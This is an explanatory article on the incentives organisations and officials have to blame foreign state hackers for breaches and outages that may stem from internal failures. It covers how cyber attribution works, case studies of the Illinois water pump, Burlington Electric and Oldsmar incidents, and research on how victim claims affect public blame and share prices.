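# Incentives for Firms and Officials to Blame Foreign Hackers for Internal Failures

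## What it means to blame foreign hackers for an internal failure

When an organisation loses its customers' data or its computer systems stop working, it may tell the public that hackers working for a foreign government are responsible. Security specialists call a government body that carries out cyber operations, or a group working for one, a "state actor" or "nation-state actor". Foreign government hackers do real damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) lists operations by foreign states against American companies and government agencies, some to spy or steal and some to destroy equipment, and names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the leading threats. But breaches and outages also result from internal failures, which are causes within the organisation's control, such as a design flaw, a missing safeguard, poor maintenance or a staff mistake. An organisation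 blames foreign hackers for an internal failure when it points to them even though the failure better explains the event, either because no foreign hackers took part or because they came in through a gap it should have closed.

In the first days after a failure, an organisation has to explain what happened before it has the facts, and it can blame its own mistakes or a powerful enemy. Customers and reporters want an explanation at once, and disclosure laws now force many firms to announce breaches they might once have kept quiet. Meanwhile, the engineers may still be working out which machines the intruders touched, or whether there were any intruders.

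The organization that had the failure holds most of the evidence, including the logs, the infected machines and the maintenance records, and outsiders mostly see what it decides to show them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. It found that the lawyers who run the response to a breach frequently refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police, and increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. Their main aim is to keep damaging documents out of later lawsuits, not to invent a culprit, but the practice leaves little evidence for anyone who wants to check a public statement.

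US firms' breach notices have also become less informative. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report*, 65% of notices in 2024 and 70% in 2025 gave no information about the attack. In the first half of 2026, only 24% described the method of attack, the lowest share on the Center's records, according to its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026). These figures suggest that most organisations blame neither foreign hackers nor an internal failure, and say as little as they can. Those that do name a culprit early may find that people go on believing them. Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* takes up the political scientist Marcus Schulzke's argument that people dislike ambiguity about a threatening event, and that many make up their minds before a confident finding arrives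 because it takes so long.

### Which machine, which person, which government

Attribution means judging who carried out a cyber operation and how certain that judgement is. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* splits it into three questions (which machine was used, which person gave the commands, and which party is ultimately responsible) and uses an invented case to show how much the answers can differ. An intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, an 84-year-old whose machine the intruder has also taken over. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, is typing the commands in Greece. The group's head is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service, and two weeks earlier the officer complained to him over dinner about the San Francisco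 facility.

Finding the machine is mostly technical work. Investigators read network logs, examine any malware (hostile software) on the victim's computer and ask internet providers which customer was using a given address. These traces lead to Karen first. *Cyber Threats to Elections*, a glossary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, calls a computer like hers a hop point, an intermediate system that disguises where the attacker really is. Investigators need access to it to find the next link, and they may not be able to trace the attack any further.

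Even a trace that reaches Greece does not show who was typing, since somebody may have stolen George's password. Lin's investigators identify the person with other evidence, such as a user name in the malware that also appears on a dating profile, or a question about the facility's security that George posted on a private Chinese forum eight days before the attack. Automation makes this step harder. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that AI systems may carry out operations with little or no direct human intervention, which obscures the human decision investigators are looking for.

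It is harder still to establish whether a government stands behind George. An intercepted message or an informant in a minister's office might reveal an order. Without such evidence, investigators weigh motive and past hostility, and somebody has to decide how much involvement counts. A government may forbid hacking but fail to stop it, or it may tolerate hacking, encourage it, direct it, or do it with its own staff. As Lin notes, there is no international agreement on how much involvement makes a state responsible, and the facts of his story could support a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. A company that announces a "nation-state attack" has taken a position on state responsibility, perhaps without realizing that this is a separate question from who did the hacking.

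*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree, and that uncertainty tends to rise as the analysis moves from how the intruder got in to who wanted it done and why. Careful investigators therefore attach a level of confidence to their conclusions. According to the Congressional Research Service, high confidence means that investigators see no reasonable doubt and no viable alternative culprit; moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible; and low confidence means that the evidence points to a particular actor but has significant gaps. The US intelligence guidelines that Lin quotes warn that even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. When the security firm Mandiant linked a hacking group to a unit of the Chinese army in 2013, it had seven years of intrusions to study and claimed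 high confidence. It still acknowledged the unlikely alternative that some other well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers might have been doing the same work right outside the unit's gates.

Early judgements rest on less information, and Lin considers them generally less believable than later ones. A firm that names a foreign government in its first week is answering the hardest of the three questions when it has the least evidence. The Congressional Research Service ranks attribution claims by authority. Court verdicts rank highest, followed by indictments and official statements, then research by security firms, then press reports that cite unnamed officials. Victims' own claims about who attacked them rank last, grouped with social media claims as "conjecture".

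### Four situations

An outsider needs to know both who attacked and whether ordinary precautions would have stopped the attack. The same press statement, "foreign government hackers did this", deserves a different verdict in each of the following situations.

| Situation | Invented example |
|---|---|
| There was no attack | A city's payroll system crashes after a botched update, and the mayor blames foreign hackers. |
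| Somebody attacked, but not a state | A bored student guesses a hospital administrator's password, and the hospital announces a "nation-state" intrusion. |
| A state attacked, and ordinary precautions would have stopped it | A foreign spy agency enters an insurer through a software flaw for which a free repair had been available for five months. |
| A state attacked, and reasonable precautions would not have stopped it | A foreign spy agency enters a well-run bank through a flaw that even the software's maker did not know about. |

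If there was no attack, the whole account is false. A computer can misbehave because its programmers made an error or because somebody gave it the wrong input, so the question of who was behind an attack arises only once investigators have concluded that there was foul play. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, wrongly blamed a 2017 outage on a flood of hostile traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence distinguishes an attack, which is an attempt to disrupt or damage a system, from a scan, which only probes a system for weaknesses, and it describes scanning as extremely common. An organisation that searches its logs for the day of an outage will therefore probably find foreign scans, which may have nothing to do with the outage but can seem to support the claim of an attack.

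An organisation that blames a foreign government for an attack by a criminal or a student is still a victim, but it has named the wrong culprit. It can make this error by assuming that only a government could have carried out such a clever intrusion. Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, caution that the sophistication of an attack may not be enough to determine its origin. Sophistication is still some evidence, though few breaches resemble Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Analysts suspected states of making Stuxnet partly because it targeted particular industrial controllers and used several previously unknown software flaws, which attackers normally hoard.

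A state attack that ordinary precautions would have stopped is the most awkward of the four to judge, because every word of the organisation's statement can be true. "A foreign government took the data" sounds like a full explanation of the loss, and most listeners will assume that government hackers use methods no ordinary defence can withstand. That assumption is often wrong. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* proposes grading operations by what the intruders actually did, including where they got their tools, how well they hid, how firmly they kept their access and how many mistakes they made. The Equation group, quite likely a division of the US National Security Agency, is at the top of the scale because it planted code so deep in hard drives that wiping the disk did not remove it. But a state that can do this may have reasons to use something simpler.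 The attacker's identity is therefore weak evidence of how hard the attack was to stop, so the public learns almost nothing about that from the organisation's statement.

The credit bureau Equifax is a real example. After its 2017 breach, its former chief executive told a US Senate panel that an employee had failed to install a fix for a flaw in the company's software. Equifax was also hinting at state hackers, and Knake (2017), in *On Corporate Data Breaches, Blame the Victim*, mocked the suggestion that this made it blameless: "who can stop the Chinese?" The hint turned out to be well founded, since US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military in 2020, but the fix had still not been installed. Yahoo's 2014 breach, for which US prosecutors charged Russian intelligence officers, raises the same difficulty.

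Knake goes beyond this distinction and would hold companies liable whether or not they were negligent, because they are the ones who can reduce the danger. A court once held a bottler liable for an exploding soda bottle on similar grounds. Such liability may be good policy, but it does not help in judging whether a statement was fair, which depends heavily on whether the company could have kept the intruders out.

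If reasonable precautions would not have stopped the attack, blaming the foreign state is accurate and there is no internal failure to hide. But it can be hard to judge which precautions were reasonable, because that depends on what the organisation knew and could afford at the time, and hindsight makes most gaps look obvious. An organisation that could not have prevented a break-in through an unknown flaw can still be at fault for the size of the loss, because precautions also affect how far an intruder can move once inside and how soon somebody notices.

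### Lies, overstatements and mistakes

Someone who wrongly blames a foreign state may be lying, careless or honestly mistaken. Speakers lie if they say that a foreign state attacked while believing that it did not. They are careless if they turn an investigator's "possibly" into "certainly", or never ask. They are honestly mistaken if they had decent grounds and claimed no more than those grounds supported, but later evidence points elsewhere. An executive can also deceive people without strictly lying, by announcing a real state attack while knowing that the public will wrongly conclude that nothing could have prevented it.

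An organisation can issue a statement that some of its staff know is false without anyone having lied, because the engineer who knows about the botched update may never speak to the press officer who writes the statement. However, an honest mistake becomes a lie if the spokesman repeats it after the engineers have corrected it.

A sophistication claim is a statement that the attacker was too skilled for ordinary defences to stop. It is harder to disprove than a claim that names the attacker, and almost no finding can contradict it, because "sophisticated" has no agreed meaning. The Belfer Center complains that the word too often means only that the attack succeeded. A sophistication claim accuses no government, but it can still prompt listeners to think of a foreign state.

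Judging any particular case therefore takes five pieces of information:

- What exactly did the organisation say?
- When did it say it, and did it repeat or correct the statement later?
- What did the speaker know at that moment?
- What did a later inquiry find, and how much authority did that inquiry have?
- Did the speaker name a foreign state or only imply one?

The third is usually the hardest to get. Without it, one can show that a statement was wrong, but seldom that it was a lie. In August 2015, the British telecommunications company TalkTalk described a breach of its mobile sales site as "sophisticated and coordinated", and in October it blamed another breach on a "significant and sustained" cyber attack. The Belfer Center recounts that at least one of the breaches reportedly used a method of entry that had existed for many years, and that the police arrested three teenagers and a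 20-year-old. TalkTalk did not name a state in either quoted phrase. Both phrases look overstated, "sophisticated" more so than "sustained", since teenagers could carry out a persistent attack. Whether anyone at TalkTalk lied depends on what its managers had learned from their own engineers by the day of each statement, which the arrests and the age of the technique don't show.

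## How a wrong attribution to a foreign state comes about

Several people have usually handled the story before an organisation such as TalkTalk makes a public statement, and any of them may have got it wrong. A typical wrong attribution starts when a machine malfunctions. Somebody searches the logs, finds a foreign internet address or a known piece of malware, and writes a hurried note. The note reaches a government office, which circulates its own report. Somebody leaks the report, and officials then have to comment publicly. Each person tends to see less of the original evidence than the one before, and people drop words like "possibly" as they pass the story on.

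| Step | What can go wrong | Who gains if nobody corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine misbehaves | Staff take a breakdown or a typing error for an attack | Whoever caused the breakdown |
| Somebody finds a foreign address or known malware | They assume that it identifies the attacker, or that it explains the breakdown | Whoever maintains the machine |
| An employee or contractor writes a note | A guess turns into a statement | The writer, who looks vigilant |
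| A government centre circulates a report | Officials treat the note as confirmed and fill in missing details | The centre, whose job is to find such threats |
| Somebody leaks the report | Readers get the conclusion without the evidence | The leaker, and reporters with a scoop |
| An official or manager speaks in public | The speaker repeats a claim that nobody has checked | Agencies that want money, and managers who would otherwise have to explain a failure |

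Foreign addresses and known malware look like hard evidence, but they can mislead investigators because hackers route traffic through other people's computers and use other people's tools. Grossman's *False hack attributions carry dangerous risks* gives a hypothetical example in which a Polish researcher finds an unknown software flaw and sells it to an American broker, who turns it into a working tool and sells that to the CIA. An insider steals the tool and it ends up with Russia's FSB, which hires criminals in Britain to use it through hacked servers in China. An investigator might wrongly blame the CIA based on the tool alone, or China based on the traffic alone.

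### The Illinois water pump, 2011

In early November 2011, a pump failed at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois. On 8 November an employee called in a computer repairman, who checked the control system's logs and found a connection from a Russian internet address in June. The user name beside it belonged to Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the system.

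Mimlitz had made the connection himself. Zetter (2011) reports in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* that he was on holiday in Russia with his family when somebody from the water district rang his mobile phone and asked him to look at some charts. He logged in and looked at them without changing anything, and didn't mention where he was.

The district passed the log entry to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), out of what one of its trustees later called "an abundance of caution". From there it reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a "fusion center" in which state police share information with federal agencies. On 10 November the center issued a report, "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", which claimed that an intruder from Russia had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out. According to Mimlitz, the logs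 showed no such switching. The report's writers apparently assumed that hackers had stolen his password. They also cited two or three months of "glitches" in the remote access system, which Mimlitz put down to an old computer and another contractor's botched changes. Nobody at the center telephoned him, although his name was in the log.

The center sent the report to a mailing list of emergency managers and others. It reached Joe Weiss, the managing partner of an industrial control system security firm, who wrote about it on his blog and gave details to reporters. On 18 November the security journalist Krebs (2011) relayed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) statement that there was "no credible corroborated data" of a risk to infrastructure. By then dozens of news stories were reporting that a hacker had destroyed American infrastructure for the first time.

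ICS-CERT, the DHS team that handles emergencies in industrial control systems, learned of the report only on 16 November. It sent people to Springfield to interview staff and inspect the equipment. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, found no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia or any other foreign source. ICS-CERT was still working out why the pump had failed. Mimlitz said the logs suggested an ordinary electrical or mechanical fault.

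The water district had little to hide. It had lost one pump, its customers had noticed nothing, and it had reported a puzzling log entry without publicly accusing anybody. The fusion center, which made the accusation, was not responsible for the pump, but it had to account for the report once it proved wrong. A spokeswoman for the Illinois State Police told Zetter that DHS and other agencies had compiled the report, while DHS replied that a report of its own would have needed approval from six offices. The center's internal review focused on how Weiss had obtained the document, and the spokeswoman left it to the other agencies to find out how the mistakes got in.

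### The Burlington Electric laptop, 2016

On 29 December 2016, DHS and the FBI published a report on "Grizzly Steppe", their name for a Russian hacking campaign aimed at that year's US election. The report came with a list of internet addresses that DHS warned utilities to watch for. At the Burlington Electric Department, a city-owned utility in Vermont, an alert for these addresses went off when an employee checked a Yahoo email account.

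The utility reported the alert to federal authorities on 30 December, and unnamed officials told the *Washington Post*. That evening the newspaper reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. The utility's general manager, Neale Lunderville, complained in WAMC's *Burlington Electric emphasizes no threat from suspicious activity* (2017) that the *Post* had not contacted the utility before publishing. The next day the newspaper withdrew its central claim because the laptop was not connected to the grid. A second *Post* story on 2 January undermined most of its remaining claims. *What the Washington Post's Hacked Electrical Grid Report Got Wrong* (Hackett, 2017) recounts that investigators had found malware on the laptop, but it was Neutrino, a common type that criminals spread through online advertising, and was probably unrelated to the Russian campaign.

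The match with the list was weak evidence of Russian hacking, because many of the listed addresses belonged to ordinary proxy servers, which relay traffic for people who want privacy as well as for hackers. Robert Lee, the founder of the security firm Dragos, called the data "nearly useless" to teams that wanted to find and block Russian malware. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 utilities compare their traffic with such a list, and that Russian hackers are inside two of them. Both get an alert, but if 5% of the other 998 have had harmless contact with a listed address, about 50 more get one too. Only 2 of the 52 alerts, or about 4%, then come from a utility with Russian hackers inside it. In the actual case, federal officials told Burlington Electric that the same traffic had turned up elsewhere in the country.

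Hackett notes that it is unclear whether the claim about the grid arose because the officials passed on false information or because the reporters made false assumptions. The utility also contributed to the story. According to VTDigger, a Vermont news site, the utility's first statement described the malware as code "used in Grizzly Steppe", and the site relied on that statement when it reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the laptop. "The intelligence around this is not our job," Lunderville said afterwards. The utility was relying on the government's list, and the government's officials were relying on the utility's alert, so both accounts rested on the same match and neither independently confirmed the other.

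Burlington Electric had no failure to cover up either. It had suffered no outage, and a story about Russian hackers in the grid was far worse for it than the truth. On 31 December it complained publicly that officials had "improperly shared inaccurate information" (Burlington Electric Department, 2016).

### The Oldsmar water plant, 2021

On the afternoon of 5 February 2021, an employee at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people, reported that somebody had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,000. He had put it back at once. Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, told the press that there had been a cyberattack.

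Officials in the Oldsmar case did not name a foreign state, and said they did not know whether the breach had come from inside or outside the country (Connecticut Public, 2021). The case is still relevant because the doubtful step came earlier, when investigators decided that there had been an attack at all. Other people then began to suggest culprits, and one theory involved Iranian hackers who were selling access to a Florida water plant. In *Attack against Florida Water Treatment Facility*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) thought that a Russian operation made no sense and bet on a disgruntled insider, but he also assumed that somebody had done it on purpose.

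The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center (WaterISAC), through which water utilities exchange security warnings, raised the possibility of a typing error early on. An operator might have meant to change 100 to 110 but failed to delete the two trailing zeros, which would have made the figure 11,000.

Two years later Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, told a conference that the affair was a "non-event", according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). Detectives had learned that the plant's computers allowed remote access, for a consultant's convenience, and had assumed that an attacker used it. Braithwaite said the FBI concluded after four months that there had been no attack, and that its leading theory was that the employee who raised the alarm had accidentally changed the setting himself. The FBI itself said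 only that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. The sheriff's office said in April 2023 that its case was still open. Staff error is therefore the most likely explanation, but no agency has published a finding that confirms it.

It is less clear here who had something to hide. The sheriff, who made the claim, did not run the plant, and Braithwaite believed that he was trying to warn people about a real danger. The employee had a mistake to hide if the FBI's theory is right, but Braithwaite thought he had probably not realised what he had done, and a guilty man would be unlikely to call the police. The city did gain something from the hacker story. ProPublica reported that the mayor told the council the response was "a success story". But the story also exposed the city to criticism. A federal advisory pointed to weak passwords and an outdated version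 of Windows at the plant, and Braithwaite complained that people had looked on the staff as "yahoos". That gave him a reason to say later that there had been no hacker, so the FBI's more cautious wording is the better guide.

### Who gains from a foreign attacker

People around the victim may want to blame a foreign attacker even when the victim does not. Security vendors sell protection against skilled intruders, and they earn less from telling a client that a pump wore out. Weiss had been predicting an attack like the Illinois one for years, and the leaked report seemed to prove him right. This does not show that he was insincere. He was relying on an official document, and when it was discredited he said he was shocked that anyone had released it without checking.

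Vendors can also gain recognition by challenging such claims. Lee ran a security company when he criticised the Grizzly Steppe report, and Grossman was working for another, SentinelOne, when he warned against hasty attribution. A vendor with expert customers has a reputation for accuracy to protect. A firm that sells to people who cannot judge the evidence probably has a stronger incentive to tell a frightening story.

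A consultant who investigates a breach usually works for the organisation that suffered it and would like to be hired again. The consultant can favour the client without lying, by describing the intruder at length and the missing safeguard in a sentence. Legal privilege may keep the full report from anyone who could compare the two. None of the three cases is a clear example of this. In Illinois the repairman was working for the water district, but Zetter could not establish whether he or the fusion center first concluded there had been a hack.

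Public agencies gain attention and money. In April 2022 Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cited Oldsmar at a budget hearing in support of a $1 billion grant programme for states and localities. In March 2023 an EPA official referred to Oldsmar while announcing new security rules for water systems. Both examples come from CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* If the FBI finished in four months, it reached its conclusion about ten months before Easterly spoke, though nothing shows that she knew of it. The FBI would not tell the *Tampa Bay Times* when it had closed its investigation or why it had kept quiet. Other city managers thanked Braithwaite because requests for cybersecurity money had become "an absolute yes".

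Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC defended the attention that Oldsmar brought, telling CyberScoop that the threat to water plants is real and that the weaknesses investigators found there are common elsewhere. That is fair, but a wrong diagnosis can still misdirect money. Software that rejects a setting 110 times the normal one would have caught an operator's two extra zeros, which better passwords would not have done.

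Reporters can lose a story to competitors if they wait to verify it, and a later correction doesn't reach everyone who saw the original. According to the Connecticut public radio station WNPR, the *Post*'s false report about the grid stayed online for an hour after state and local officials had corrected it.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. An investigator can do this without inventing anything, by accepting a welcome answer at once but continuing to check after an unwelcome one.

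Running checks until one points abroad makes a wrong attribution more likely. Suppose that no foreign hacker was involved, and that each check has a 10% chance of wrongly pointing to one. An investigator who makes one check and accepts the result will be wrong 10% of the time. Another investigator, who would prefer to find a foreign hacker, makes up to five independent checks, stopping as soon as one points abroad. She will be wrong about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), even though she carries out every check honestly and has real evidence to cite for her conclusion.

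The remedy is to list the other explanations and look for evidence that would distinguish them. Lin gives the example of an office worker, Bill, whose spreadsheet was deleted. Network records show that the deletion came from his supervisor Susan's computer, but Susan denies it. She may have forgotten, or she may be lying. Somebody may have tricked her into deleting the file, or used her computer while impersonating her. The record fits all four explanations, so an investigator who already dislikes Susan can stop there and believe the evidence supports him. The Illinois log also fitted both a thief using Mimlitz's password and Mimlitz himself logging in on holiday, and one telephone call would have shown which was true.

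The people at the fusion center may have blamed a Russian hacker without wanting to find one. They may have been in a hurry, and they may also have seen what their work had trained them to expect, since staff at a terrorism center look for attacks and detectives look for culprits. Expecting an answer and preferring it both make people stop investigating early, and it is very hard for an outsider to tell which happened.

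### Why a wrong attribution does not prove a motive

The utilities in these three cases do not appear to have used a false story about foreign hackers to protect themselves. In each case somebody else made the claim that spread worldwide: a fusion center, unnamed federal officials and a newspaper, and a county sheriff. The utilities supplied only a log entry, an alert and a strange reading, and two of the three suffered from the publicity. Benefiting from a false story later also does not prove a motive for starting it. CISA, for example, found Oldsmar useful but had no part in the sheriff's decision to call it an attack.

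These cases show that haste, weak clues and other people's interests are enough to produce a wrong attribution. To show that an organisation was protecting itself, an accuser needs further evidence, such as an engineer's warning that managers ignored. The cases also cannot show how often organisations blame hackers on purpose. They are well known partly because outside investigators got access to the evidence, which an organisation with something to hide would try to prevent.

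A motive does not prove that an attribution is wrong, either. In July 2026 hackers disrupted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and the news spread much as it had in 2011. A fusion center sent out an alert, WaterISAC described it in a memo to its members, and somebody leaked the memo. Greenberg (2026) reports in *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* that the fusion center found the attacks "aligned" with an earlier campaign that CISA attributed to hackers affiliated with Iran. DiMolfetta (2026) was more reserved in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, writing that a memo sent to the industry mentioned Iran but did not directly present evidence against it. The utilities had reason to welcome a foreign culprit, because the intruders had come in through controllers reachable from the internet, and CISA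 was telling utilities to disconnect such devices and give them strong passwords. Unlike in 2011, however, the attack was real, and although officials had still not confirmed Iran's role at the end of July, a researcher at the security firm Claroty told Greenberg that Iranian hackers were very likely responsible.

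## Whether naming a foreign state reduces blame

The Minnesota utilities had reason to welcome a foreign culprit only if people blame a hacked organisation less when the hacker is a foreign government. Many managers assume that people do, and some findings in psychology support them, but there is little direct evidence.

### Victims, accidents and preventable crises

The public relations scholar Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, one of the leading theories of what an organisation should say after something goes wrong. It builds on psychological research into how people explain sudden, unpleasant events. People who decide that an organisation could have controlled the cause tend to get angry, think less of it and buy less from it, while those who decide it couldn't may feel sympathy instead.

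In *Crisis Management and Communications*, Coombs sorts crises into three groups by how responsible people hold the organisation. The last column below adds an invented description of a data breach for each group.

| Group | Typical crises | Blame | How a company might describe a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disasters, false rumours, sabotage by an outsider | Minimal | A foreign intelligence service broke in. |
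| Accident | Equipment or technology that fails | Low | A security product failed to raise the alarm. |
| Preventable | Human error, or managers who break the law or put people at risk | Strong | Staff left a known flaw unrepaired for five months. |

All three descriptions can be true of the same breach, so a company can try to move itself from "preventable" to "victim" by talking about the intruder and leaving out the flaw. Any outside attacker helps with this, but if the attacker is a criminal or a student, people can still ask why the company did not keep them out. A foreign government's reputation for skill seems to explain why the company failed to do so.

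The theory also gives reasons why naming a foreign state might not reduce blame. An organisation that has had similar crises before, or has treated its customers badly, attracts more blame, so a "victim" crisis can harm it as much as an accident would harm another organisation. The organisation can also only propose which group its crisis belongs to, and reporters and the public may prefer a rival description from a source they find more credible, such as a former employee who knows about the unrepaired flaw.

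Data breaches are hard to place in the scheme. Knight and Nurse (2020), in *A Framework for Effective Corporate Communication after Cyber Security Incidents*, note that it is unclear whether a hacked organisation is a victim, because somebody broke in, or is responsible, because its security was inadequate. Most people probably think it is a bit of both. The question is whether hearing more about the attacker makes them give less thought to the organisation's security.

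### Experiments on hacked companies

*Experimental Measurement of Attitudes Regarding Cybercrime* (Graves, Acquisti and Anderson, 2014) provides the most direct evidence. US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read a short story in which a man called Tom Smith finds a security flaw in the Acme Insurance Company's website and downloads customer records, usually 100,000 of them. The researchers ran six experiments and changed one detail of the story in each. Readers rated several things from 1 to 7, including how wrongful Smith's actions were and how responsible Acme was for the crime.

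In one experiment, with 361 usable responses, the researchers varied Smith's motive for breaking into Acme. They presented him as a student of internet security, an activist looking for evidence of corporate corruption, or a profiteer who meant to sell trade secrets. Readers thought the profiteer's actions significantly more wrongful than those of the other two, but Smith's motive made no significant difference to how responsible they held Acme.

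Acme's own conduct did affect how responsible readers held it. In another experiment, with 276 usable responses, some readers learned that Acme had installed the latest security updates on its servers and others that it had not. The second group held Acme more responsible, by 0.42 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. At that effect size, a reader with an even chance of rating Acme's responsibility above a given point when it had installed the updates would have about a 66% chance when it had not. The number of stolen records mattered too, but each tenfold increase added only 0.064, so going from 10 records to a million would add about 0.32, less than the effect of the missing updates. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

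These results suggest that describing the attacker may not help a company escape blame, but they do not show whether naming a foreign state would. All three versions of Tom Smith were private individuals working alone, without a government's resources. People might reasonably think a company should be able to stop any Tom Smith, whatever his motive, but not the Russian security services. The experiment also had only about 120 readers for each motive, so it could have missed a small effect.

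The best evidence on the other side comes from the marketing researchers Paolo Antonetti and Ilaria Baghi. They compared three responses a company might give after a cyberattack: accepting responsibility, rejecting it, or saying that it is a victim too. *Shifting the Blame* (Muncaster, 2024) describes their five studies. In four of them, people read about an invented attack and the company's response, and in the fifth, executives considered a possible attack on their own organisation. Most participants saw only one response, so they were not comparing different wordings.

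Antonetti and Baghi report in *Communication after a cyber-attack* that claiming to be a victim often worked better than either alternative, but only if the company showed that the attack had really harmed it and people had no reasonable suspicion that it was partly to blame. The claim was more persuasive if people already thought well of the organisation and if they thought the attackers were highly competent. They conclude that organisations can gain by persuading the public that their attackers are technically skilled, and *Cyberattacks* (Antonetti, 2025) recommends this to companies.

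This gives companies an incentive to claim that an attack was sophisticated. It probably also gives them an incentive to name a foreign state, since people tend to think of government hackers as very competent, but that is a guess. Antonetti and Baghi write about "cyber-criminals" throughout, and people may react differently to a foreign government. For instance, they may find it more frightening than a skilled criminal, or suspect the company of making excuses.

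The condition about suspicion matters most for an organisation with an internal failure to hide. If people already know about the unrepaired flaw, claiming to be a victim will not work, and Antonetti warns that it could be counterproductive if somebody proves negligence. The claim is therefore safest for organisations with nothing to hide. Others can use it only while nobody else knows about the failure, which gives them a reason to speak early and say little about the cause. Antonetti told Muncaster that claiming victimhood makes sense as "an alternative to having to highlight exactly what went wrong", not as a way to deny responsibility. He meant this as advice to companies whose failures are unclear, but a company whose managers know exactly what went wrong can also follow it.

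Two security executives gave Muncaster reasons to doubt that the advice would work outside an experiment. James Scobey of Keeper Security argued that an outsider can get in only if some control fails, so every breach implies some responsibility. Adam Marrè of Arctic Wolf pointed out that nobody blames a shop for a burglary if it had locks and an alarm, but computer systems have no accepted equivalent, so people blame the hacked company even if it has spent millions on security. Researchers can tell the readers in an experiment what precautions the company took, but after a real breach the company's critics will argue about that for months.

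Details unrelated to a company's defences can also affect how much people blame it. Miller and Angelis, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effects of Individuality on Responses*, surveyed 400 people about data thefts. Respondents blamed the business less, and the people whose data was stolen more, when the thieves had targeted a few named individuals rather than a large customer database. In the University of Lynchburg's *The Blame Game*, Angelis advises companies to describe a targeted theft as a sophisticated operation, so that other customers do not conclude that any amateur could have done it. After a mass breach, he advises them to accept responsibility loudly and pay compensation. The survey supports his distinction between the two kinds of breach, but the article gives no data on whether stressing the thief's skill helps.

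None of these studies compares a state attacker with a criminal one while keeping the rest of the breach the same. Researchers could easily make this comparison by telling one group of readers that a foreign intelligence service had broken into Acme, telling another that a criminal gang had done it, and telling half of each group that Acme had not installed its updates. If naming the foreign service reduced blame only when Acme had installed them, it would help only companies that had not been negligent. If it reduced blame in both cases, negligent companies would have a strong reason to name a state. The existing results suggest the first outcome, since readers cared about the updates and Antonetti and Baghi's effect depended on the absence of suspicion, but nobody can be confident of that without the test.

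### Real breaches and share prices

Experiments measure what people think a few minutes after reading a story. Studies of real breaches include months of news coverage and actual money, but it is much harder to tell what caused what.

Kuipers and Schonheit (2021), in *Data breaches and effective crisis communication*, compared eight companies that had recovered from breaches to different degrees. Denial ultimately damaged reputations. Companies did better if they kept mainly to one approach and gave customers detailed explanations and guidance. Consistent and prompt apologies, compensation and repairs also helped. Coombs's scheme puts blaming an outsider, which he calls "scapegoating", close to denial, so the result counts somewhat against naming a foreign state. But a company that blames Russia admits there was a breach, and people may forgive that more easily than a claim that nothing happened.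 With eight cases, it is also hard to separate the effect of what the companies said from the effect of how bad the breaches were, since a company may deny more when its breach is worse.

Whom a company blames for a breach may also matter less than whether it discloses the breach first. Coombs describes a study by Claeys and Cauberghe which found that the type of response an organisation gave to a crisis affected its reputation only when others disclosed the crisis first. If that holds for breaches, a company that discloses one first would gain little more by adding that the hackers were foreign.

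Economists have mostly studied share prices. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved that day without news of the attack, usually from the movement of the whole market, and treat the difference between the actual and estimated movements as the attack's effect. Of the 45 articles that Knight and Nurse reviewed, 15 discussed how the stock market reacts to breaches, and most of these reported an initial fall.

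Dewan and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, examined 776 attacks on US listed companies between 2012 and 2022. On average, a company lost $309.33 million in market value on the day of the news and $618.65 million over a three-day window. These averages reflect the size of listed companies, since a 1% fall takes $300 million off a company worth $30 billion. Shares fell further if the attack was severe or influential outlets such as the *Financial Times* and CNN covered it. They also fell further for companies that had never been attacked before. Under Coombs's theory, a history of crises should make the damage worse, but investors are judging future profits and may already have expected breaches at a company with a record of them.

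Dewan and Ali compared attacks by their severity, their novelty and the prominence of the coverage, not by whether a state or a criminal was responsible. Share prices also fall after attacks by states, but this does not show whether they would have fallen further if criminals had done the same damage. A simple comparison of state and criminal attacks would not show this either, because the two groups often seek different things. Criminals often want customer data they can sell, and states may want designs or military secrets, so a difference in share prices could reflect what the hackers took rather than who they were.

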